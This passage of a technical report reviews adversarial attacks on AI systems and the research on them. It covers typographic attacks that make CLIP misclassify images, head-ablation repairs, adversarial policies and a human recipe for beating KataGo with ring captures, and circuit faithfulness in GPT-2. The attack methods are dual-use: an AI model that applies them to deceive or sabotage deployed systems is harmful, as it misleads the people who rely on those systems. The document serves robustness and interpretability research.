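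The set-up did not guarantee all of the result. The ordinary network had the same weak features and kept them all when the data were sparse enough, so weakness alone does not explain the loss. But the experiment tests whether adversarial training discards signals that are smaller than the attack. For Ilyas and colleagues, non-robust features also predict a class label, and an attack can make them favour the wrong class. Elimadi's network has no classes and only copies its input. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and notes that the models can be sensitive to the ratio of the two strengths. Trying many strengths between 0.2 and 6.0 would show whether features disappear at the point where the attack can just overwhelm them.

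Elimadi also reports that the features the network dropped had more harmful overlaps than those it kept. This finding adds little, because the calculation rescales the weights first. Before rescaling, a dropped feature has almost no length, so its direction hardly affects what the network does.

### What has been shown in toys and in real networks

Experiments on toy models give good evidence of a causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. Changing the amount of superposition changed how vulnerable the models were, and changing their robustness also changed the amount of superposition. Experimenters also predicted the direction of individual attacks from how the features overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images suggests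 that it isn't, because the task has essentially one feature to represent and fitting wrong labels was enough to make the network fragile.

For real image classifiers, the strongest causal evidence still concerns the training data. Ilyas and colleagues changed that data and obtained networks that were more robust, or that had learned from the perturbations alone. The evidence about superposition in these networks is mostly correlational and partly contradictory, and Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in deep networks. Reducing superposition throughout a full-sized classifier, without adversarial training, and then attacking it would settle most of this, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition in this way. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying network designs that discourage it from the start.

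## Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces an example in which CLIP labelled a photograph of an apple an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the apple. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Unlike the pixel changes in the previous section, the note is easy to see, and the attacker needs only pen and paper.

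### How CLIP compares images with captions

Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million images with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. At each training step, CLIP receives N images with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to the rest. This amounts to two multiple-choice tasks, picking the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption (*Generative Models*, 2026).

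To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". For an image vector x and caption vectors t₁ to t_K, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(s·cos(x, t_k)) / Σ exp(s·cos(x, t_j)), summed over all K captions,

where s is a scale factor learned in training. A large s makes small differences in similarity decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 100 and that a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.27 to the "apple" caption and 0.24 to the "iPod" caption. Apple is then e³, or about 20, times as probable. If a note raises the second similarity to 0.29, iPod becomes e², or about 7, times as probable.

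Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the image, so recognising those words probably helps CLIP match images to captions. Nothing in its training teaches it to distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of the thing's written name.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of the failure based on the model's neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and looked at which images most activated the neurons in its last convolutional layer. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and the written word "spider". They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, while another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

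A written word can activate a CLIP neuron for a concept when the thing itself is absent. OpenAI's summary *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance" neuron that responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a meerkat, CLIP gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%.

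However, the dollar signs change activity throughout the network, so the experiment does not isolate the finance neuron as the cause. The neuron would also be a poor target for a repair because, by the last layer, it responds to both objects and their written names. Removing it would probably impair the recognition of real piggy banks. A repair would need to target a part of the network that still processes objects and written names separately.

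### Where the written word enters

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found such a place in five CLIP models whose image encoders are vision transformers, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. These encoders have a token for each patch of the image and a class token, whose final state becomes the image's vector. A word in the image starts out in a few patch tokens, and it can affect the classification only if attention heads carry information about it to the class token.

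The researchers took photographs from ImageNet-100, a set with 100 classes, and pasted the name of a wrong class at a random position on each. They trained two probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the pasted word. The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, exceeding 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models.

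Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. In ViT-B, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token also tended to rise after attention blocks and fall after MLP blocks, with exceptions in the deepest layers. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks compress or discard information. The blocks can't have permanently discarded the word, since a linear probe recovers it almost perfectly at the end of the network. An MLP block may only have re-encoded the word in a form that a linear probe misses.

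### Choosing heads and removing them

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues pasted text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so that they knew which patches contained it. They scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that fell on the patches with text. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All were in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved sharply only after the layers that contained them.

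This score measures only where a head attends, so the researchers then tested how heads affect the answer. They ablated heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero and leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. They kept a head ablated only if accuracy on attacked images rose. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had dropped by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had not helped.

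The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation. In the reading test, the model had to match a picture of a word to one of a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked images | Clean images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
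| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Removing at most about a tenth of the heads recovered 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack in ViT-g and 72 to 73% in the other models. Model size made little difference.

The stopping rule guarantees that accuracy falls little on clean ImageNet-100 images, so other data are a better test. On clean photographs of food and aircraft, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. The heads had been chosen using pasted computer type, but removing them also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three attack sets consisting largely of photographed sticky notes. In a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions, misleading written labels cut accuracy on one melanoma set from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads selected for that model raised it to 81.4%.

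Another experiment gradually varied the heads' influence. For each selected head, the researchers set how much attention the class token gave to itself and divided the rest among the patches in their original proportions. The more attention went to the patches, the better the attack worked. This is good causal evidence that these heads carry the word to the class token. The heads also respond to text that was already in an image. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head attended more to the patches of ordinary photographs when the photographs contained watermarks or copyright notices.

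### Finding heads without labels or training

Dyslexify needs images with class labels, because it measures accuracy after each removal. Its initial ranking also relies on attention alone, and a head can attend to a text patch without passing on anything specific to it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, instead score what the head transmits. They choose a direction in the head's output space. Let Aⱼ be the class token's attention to token j, and let Vⱼ be how strongly that token's contribution points in the chosen direction. The head's output in that direction is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. Raising the attention score of token j slightly, before the scores are normalised, changes F at the rate

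Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

The rate is high only if the head attends to the token and the token's V is above the attention-weighted average, F. For example, a head might divide its attention equally between a text patch and a background patch. If V is 2 for the text and 0 for the background, F is 1 and the text patch's rate is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If V is 1 for both, F is still 1, but the text patch's rate is 0. Dyslexify's attention score would be 0.5 in both cases.

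Liu and colleagues draw the directions at random, 16 for every dimension of the head's output, whereas researchers would usually train a sparse autoencoder or a similar network to get them. To calculate a score, they average the positive rates over text patches and over other patches, then divide the text average by the sum of the two. A head counts as text-focused if its mean score is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer. The search used 1,280 images and took 7.5 to 45.7 seconds per model. It requires text pasted at known positions, but no class labels or training.

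The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removes the need for pasted text but reintroduces training. The researchers trained a sparse dictionary, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, with separate features for each head. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most and computed a clarity score, which measures how similar those images are to one another. A feature for Siamese cats scores high, while one for lettering scores low because posters, product labels and watermarks have little in common except text. The method suppresses heads whose features score unusually low. The dictionary can also supply directions for the text-attribution score described above.

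The table compares accuracy averaged over the five models. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 attacked photographs. The "edited" set contains ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model added signs, billboards and other text.

| Method | What the search needs | RTA-100 | Edited | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify | Class labels, pasted text | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
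| Random directions | Pasted text | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Dictionary, clarity score | Training on unlabelled images | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Dictionary, text attribution | Training, pasted text | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

Liu and colleagues got the Dyslexify figures by rerunning the method themselves. Hufe and colleagues used more data and reached 68.5% on RTA-100, which narrows the gap. The trained dictionary did no better than random directions, so its advantage is that the clarity score works without any added text.

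A control with random heads supports the claim that the heads' location matters. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity score. Suppressing a random set changed accuracy on attacked images by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and usually did much more damage on clean images. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points. In every model this gain was larger than that from the best random set, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

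### Whether the methods find the same heads

None of the three papers compares its heads individually with another's, but the published details allow a partial comparison. Both later methods searched only the last fifth of each network, or the last two or three of twelve layers in ViT-B. Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6, so neither later method could have selected it. Yet ViT-B's accuracy on RTA-100 after the repair is almost the same with Dyslexify (68.3%) as with random directions (68.7%). The repair can therefore be made at more than one set of heads, and none of these sets is the only location of the failure.

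The two later methods probably agree more closely with each other. In ViT-B, random directions and the dictionary's text-attribution score give the same accuracy to one decimal place on RTA-100, on the edited images and on clean images, which suggests that the two methods select the same or nearly the same heads. Their results differ slightly in the larger models.

The text-attribution score picks out heads that respond to the look of script, whether or not it spells anything, so "reading" is too specific a word for what they do. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pasted words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads hardly changed in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and remained similar in ViT-H (0.79). In ViT-B, even blank borders gave a fairly useful ranking, so some of its supposed text heads may simply attend to the edges of images.

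### What the repair costs

The main drawback, a reduced ability to read text, hardly shows up in tests on clean photographs because they contain little text. Dyslexify cut word recognition by 12 to 31 percentage points, and by more than half in ViT-B. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the repaired models where reading text is useful. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss for either of their methods.

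One variant suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. With heads chosen by clarity score, this reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%. The variant is unlikely to preserve the model's ability to read, because text triggers the suppression whether it is a misleading note or a street sign that the user wants to read.

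Hufe and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't require knowledge of the network's internals. They ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. Accuracy on images with pasted text rose to between 68.5% and 80.8%, higher than with Dyslexify for every model, and accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify's ablation adds no computation once the heads are known. But on this evidence, someone who only wants better classifications has little reason to prefer the ablation.

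### Why this failure was easier to locate than most

The experimenters knew which patches contained the misleading word, and they could paste any word onto any photograph. A pixel-level attack spreads small changes over the whole image, so there are no particular patches to examine. The failure also comes from the network's ability to read, which relies partly on different heads from those that recognise objects. In ViT-H, suppressing four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5% and left clean accuracy unchanged. If the same heads had carried both the word and the object, suppressing them would have impaired object recognition too.

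The class token also matters, because everything that affects CLIP's answer must reach it, and only attention can carry information there from the patches. Many larger vision-language models instead pass all the patch tokens to a language model, so the written word can affect the answer by many routes. Liu and colleagues searched the image encoders of such models and set the selected heads' outputs to zero, but the gains were small. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly on clean images but only 49.9% on the easiest attacked set, and zeroing the heads raised this to 52.3%. In a separate run, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads worked just as well on that set. The InternVL3.5 models hardly improved.

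## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human, yet they lose to opponents that a beginner can beat. These opponents can only place stones under the same rules as the program, whereas the attacker in the previous section could write any word on a photograph.

### Capture, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

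Most groups of stones branch like a tree, but occasionally one loops back and connects to itself, forming a ring with enemy stones inside. The opponent captures a ring like any other group, by filling every empty point that touches it, inside and out. The ring's owner can often prevent this by capturing the stones inside first.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Most of these experiments use KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Given a board position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of steps it explores before each move is called the number of visits.

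Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. To predict replies during search, it queried KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions and deeper searches as it began to win.

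The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by inducing KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against this patched version, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring and then capture the ring. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table gives its results against KataGo without the patch.

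| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond 128 visits it plays better than any human. At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The attacker plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. It wins only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

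Deeper search helps KataGo, but the attacker can partly compensate. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits. But an attacker trained against deeper searches set its traps earlier, so KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture of the ring, up from 6.4. In five positions from games KataGo played with 1 million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

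### Human players and other programs

People can use the same strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how to beat a Go program. The player lets the program surround a small group, keeps the surrounding stones from breaking out, and then starts to fill their liberties. The player should do this even if the program seems likely to win the race based on a count of liberties, because it tends to play elsewhere instead of defending.

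Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search predicted their replies using KataGo's network. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

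A person can therefore describe the failure in a few sentences and reproduce it against programs with different weights. This means the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, or on a peculiarity of one set of weights as some of the pixel perturbations described earlier do.

### Three defences and the renewed attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

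To defend against the attack, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer won any games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The developers added more positions, including some from newer attacks, and these again protected KataGo against the attacks they came from. One attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. A newly trained attacker then beat the improved program in 75% of games.

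For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself. At moderate search depths, the final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but not the ninth and last. They also trained new attackers that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo.

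The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which attention can carry information between any two parts of the board within one layer. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans.

The table shows the results of the renewed attacks. The last column gives the attacker's training computation as a percentage of the Go program's. The attacker's total includes the computation used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

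| Program | Attack | Attacker's wins, by visits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
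| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The figure of 467% mostly reflects how briefly the researchers trained the transformer program, rather than strong resistance. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits before any additional training, and the attacker's additional training took less computation than the program's own training. Pelrine found this program the easiest of the defended ones to beat by hand.

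The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, new attackers won often only when the program searched little. The program was still superhuman, but it had lost some general strength, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The main obstacle to further rounds was the computation required, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

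In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly offers two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the network's inputs marks moves that this rule forbids in the current position, yet the network still misjudges what will follow. The attack does not use a ring, so a repair for rings would not necessarily fix this error.

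As with image classifiers, training the Go programs on attacks protected them mainly against those same attacks. The ring attackers differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, but a human who can defend against one ring can defend against nearly all of them. The programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring, which is closer to memorising examples than to learning a transferable concept, although nobody has tested this by examining what the defended networks represent.

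The latest results found for this report involve the KataGo network from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, so how well current versions resist a newly trained attacker is still an open question. Tseng and colleagues also describe a concurrent study of a network that combines convolution with attention. That network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still made mistakes.

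### Miscounting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an internal cause, which Wang and colleagues report. To judge whether a large group is safe, the network has to combine information about liberties that may be far apart. In a convolutional network, much of this information travels along the group in small steps. A signal from one liberty reaches a given stone by a single route in a branching group, but in a ring it can travel all the way round and return to where it started. If the network has no way to detect that it has already counted this liberty, it will count it again.

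Suppose a ring of 16 stones has three liberties, and a signal from each liberty moves around the ring in one direction, one stone per step. After 32 steps, each signal has passed every stone twice, so a running total would give six liberties instead of three. The network would then treat a group in serious danger as fairly safe.

The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from matched pairs of positions. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, chosen so that every group's liberties and safety, and the best next moves, stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Tseng and colleagues did a similar test with the transformer program on an 11-by-11 board, using a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. After they swapped one stone to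 break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

These edits show that closing the ring can cause the misjudgement, but they do not show that the network miscounts, because a network that recognised rings and had learned to treat them all as safe would fail the same test. Two other facts do not fit easily with a simple version of Wu's hypothesis. KataGo receives liberty counts, computed by ordinary code, as part of its input, so the error would have to arise in how later layers use or extend them. The network also misjudged some groups in which one stone of the ring was still missing, and a signal that passes only between touching stones could not travel all the way around such a ring.

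The transformer's failure is evidence against the stronger claim that convolution causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, but their experiment shows only that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. The transformer might still double-count liberties by another route, or it might fail on rings for a different reason, and in either case both programs would lose to the same strategy.

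Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets a dangerous ring, so training does little to correct a method of judging groups that fails on rings. This is compatible with Wu's hypothesis about what the error might be, since self-play would explain why the error survived training. The programs that lost to ring attacks were probably all trained in this general way, which fits the idea, but they also share other features that could be responsible. A direct test would be to train otherwise similar programs against more varied opponents and then attack them.

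The success of the first defence also does not show whether the network had been miscounting liberties or had simply seen too few rings. Wu chose the added positions partly to teach liberty counting, with versions of the same group that had different numbers of liberties, but practice on rings could have stopped the original attack in either case.

### Looking inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions without one. Each layer of the network they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with one trained on rings. When the researchers altered a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, these channels showed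 no unusual difference.

That control makes it less likely that the channels respond to just any small edit. But the comparison covers only a few positions, and the channels could respond to a ring without causing the misjudgement. Differences between the original and retrained networks also became pronounced earlier, around layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues suggest that layer 26 may show an effect of the problem rather than its origin.

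They propose these channels as a target for intervention, but neither they nor Tseng and colleagues report changing any activations. Their work identifies exactly which behaviour fails, but their internal explanation is untested. A researcher could test it by activation patching on the matched positions, copying the suspect channels from the run with the broken ring into the run with the complete ring and checking whether KataGo then estimates its chances accurately. To test the counting hypothesis, the researcher would also need to find an internal estimate of a group's liberties, show that it is too high for rings, and correct it without changing anything else. If KataGo then defended rings whose shapes had not been used to find the estimate, the miscount would be a much better candidate for the cause.

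## A name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 that leaves out the model's errors

Researchers can describe KataGo's failure on rings exactly, but nobody has tested the proposed internal cause. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, they had a tested account of the parts that carry out one simple task, but it did not cover the prompts the model gets wrong.

### How GPT-2 chooses the name

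The task is to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject, whose name appears twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses prompts built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the right name led by 3.56 logits on average.

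A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components.

Nine of the heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", three of them attend to the first "John", while the other six get the same information indirectly, through the word after the first "John". Four suppression heads then carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts a name. There, three copying heads attend to earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. A head's attention depends on how well a query vector, computed at the current word, matches a key vector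 at each earlier word. The suppression heads change the copying heads' queries to match "John" less well, so the copying heads attend more to "Mary".

The suppression heads mainly transmit the position where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in signals with the right position but a random name, the correct answer's lead fell from 3.55 to 2.45 logits. When they patched in signals with the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99.

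Of the remaining ten heads, two lower the logits of the names they attend to, and eight are backups that copy names mostly when the main copying heads are missing. Ablating all three main copying heads reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backups took over.

### What the faithfulness score measures

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts from the same template that used three different names instead of repeating one. The right name still led by 3.10 logits, or 87% of the original 3.56. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. They left the MLP blocks intact, so the circuit covers only the attention heads' part in the task.

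A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the model uses, such as the backup heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst combination found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's lead differ from the model's by up to 3.09 logits.

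The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, its median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

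A circuit can match the model's average score without reproducing its errors. In an invented example, the right name leads by 4, 4, 4 and −1 logits on four prompts in the full model, and by 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5 in the circuit. Both averages are 2.75, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it gets the fourth prompt right and the model gets it wrong.

### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

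Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They sorted prompts by whether the full model answers correctly. Correct agreement is the share of correctly answered prompts on which the circuit makes the same choice as the model. Error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, where an error means that the model preferred the repeated name.

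The tests covered the manual circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection. All three methods were used to find circuits that match GPT-2's full output distribution, including on prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, and none scored circuits directly on giving the right answer.

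They calculated faithfulness as

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0),

where m is the average lead of the right answer in the circuit (C), in the full model (M) and with everything ablated (0). The table gives faithfulness under mean ablation, and agreement in per cent under mean and resample ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean | Errors, mean | Correct, resample | Errors, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
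| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. With only two candidate names, a circuit that doesn't match an error gives the right answer. Random guessing would match half of the errors, so the circuits corrected GPT-2's errors more often than chance would. The manual circuit picked the wrong name on about 0.6% of all prompts, compared with 0.9% for GPT-2, and most of the circuit's mistakes were on prompts that GPT-2 got right.

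Error agreement was higher under resample ablation, but part of the increase may be noise. Resample ablation inserts activations from another prompt, which can push the answer either way. A circuit that becomes more random will match more of the model's errors but make fewer correct choices, as the manual circuit did.

### Whether rare errors or close calls explain the gap

A circuit search might miss the errors because they make up less than 1% of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC and gave the errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct choices. In 100,000 prompts, the new circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct choices. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar result, with agreement of 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

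Errors may also be hard for the circuit to reproduce because the model's top two answers have almost equal logits, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with prompts the model answered correctly and on which the gap between its top two candidates was the same to within 0.1 logits.

They did the same for three more tasks. In one, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument, and it gets 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. The other two, multiple-choice science questions and subtraction, come from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. The table shows the percentage agreement before and after matching for selected circuits.

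| Task and circuit | Ablation | Correct, all | Correct, matched | Errors, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, manual | Mean | 99.5 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| Names, EAP-IG | Resample | 97.8 | 73.4 | 51.8 |
| Python, manual | Mean | 77.1 | 72.9 | 35.8 |
| Python, EAP-IG | Mean | 65.6 | 56.7 | 69.4 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B, 2% of connections | Resample | 80.0 | 46.7 | 54.9 |

Close calls account for little of the manual circuit's gap on the name task. They account for more than half of the gap for EAP-IG under resample ablation, and for all of the gap for the Llama circuit, which reproduced errors slightly better than equally close correct answers. On an easier set of science questions, circuits for Gemma 2 2B with 5% to 20% of the connections still had gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points when errors were compared with equally close correct answers. On the subtraction task, only 20 of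 56 errors could be paired this way, too few for a useful comparison. Circuits therefore often fail to reproduce the model's errors, but not always, and the manual name circuit is among the clearest cases.

### Restoring the heads that carry the errors

If the manual circuit omits whatever causes GPT-2's errors, then adding the right heads should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head allowed to operate at a particular place in the prompt. They used gradients to pick promising additions and then tested them directly. The search rewarded reproduced errors, with a penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a percentage point and a small penalty for each addition.

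The final circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, it matched 75.1% of GPT-2's 225 errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Its agreement with GPT-2's correct choices fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It therefore matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct choices than the original. In a later check on 5,200 fresh prompts, agreement on correct choices fell by more, 0.85 percentage points.

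Two comparisons suggest that the choice of heads matters. Adding random heads in the same structure matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%, so even randomly chosen heads help somewhat. The researchers also tried the original circuit with a fixed bonus added to the repeated name's logit, large enough to lower correct agreement to the same 98.93%. This bias towards the wrong name matched only 20.4% of the errors. The chosen heads therefore distinguish the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong, rather than only making wrong answers more frequent. Under resample ablation, they improved agreement on both errors and correct answers.

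Zhang and colleagues then traced how the 137 recovered errors arise. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 completes with Courtney. In the enlarged circuit, information about the object changes how the suppression heads read the repeated name. Their altered output changes the copying heads' queries, and those heads then attend more to Courtney. To test this, the researchers patched only the altered suppression signal into the copying heads' queries in the original circuit. This produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

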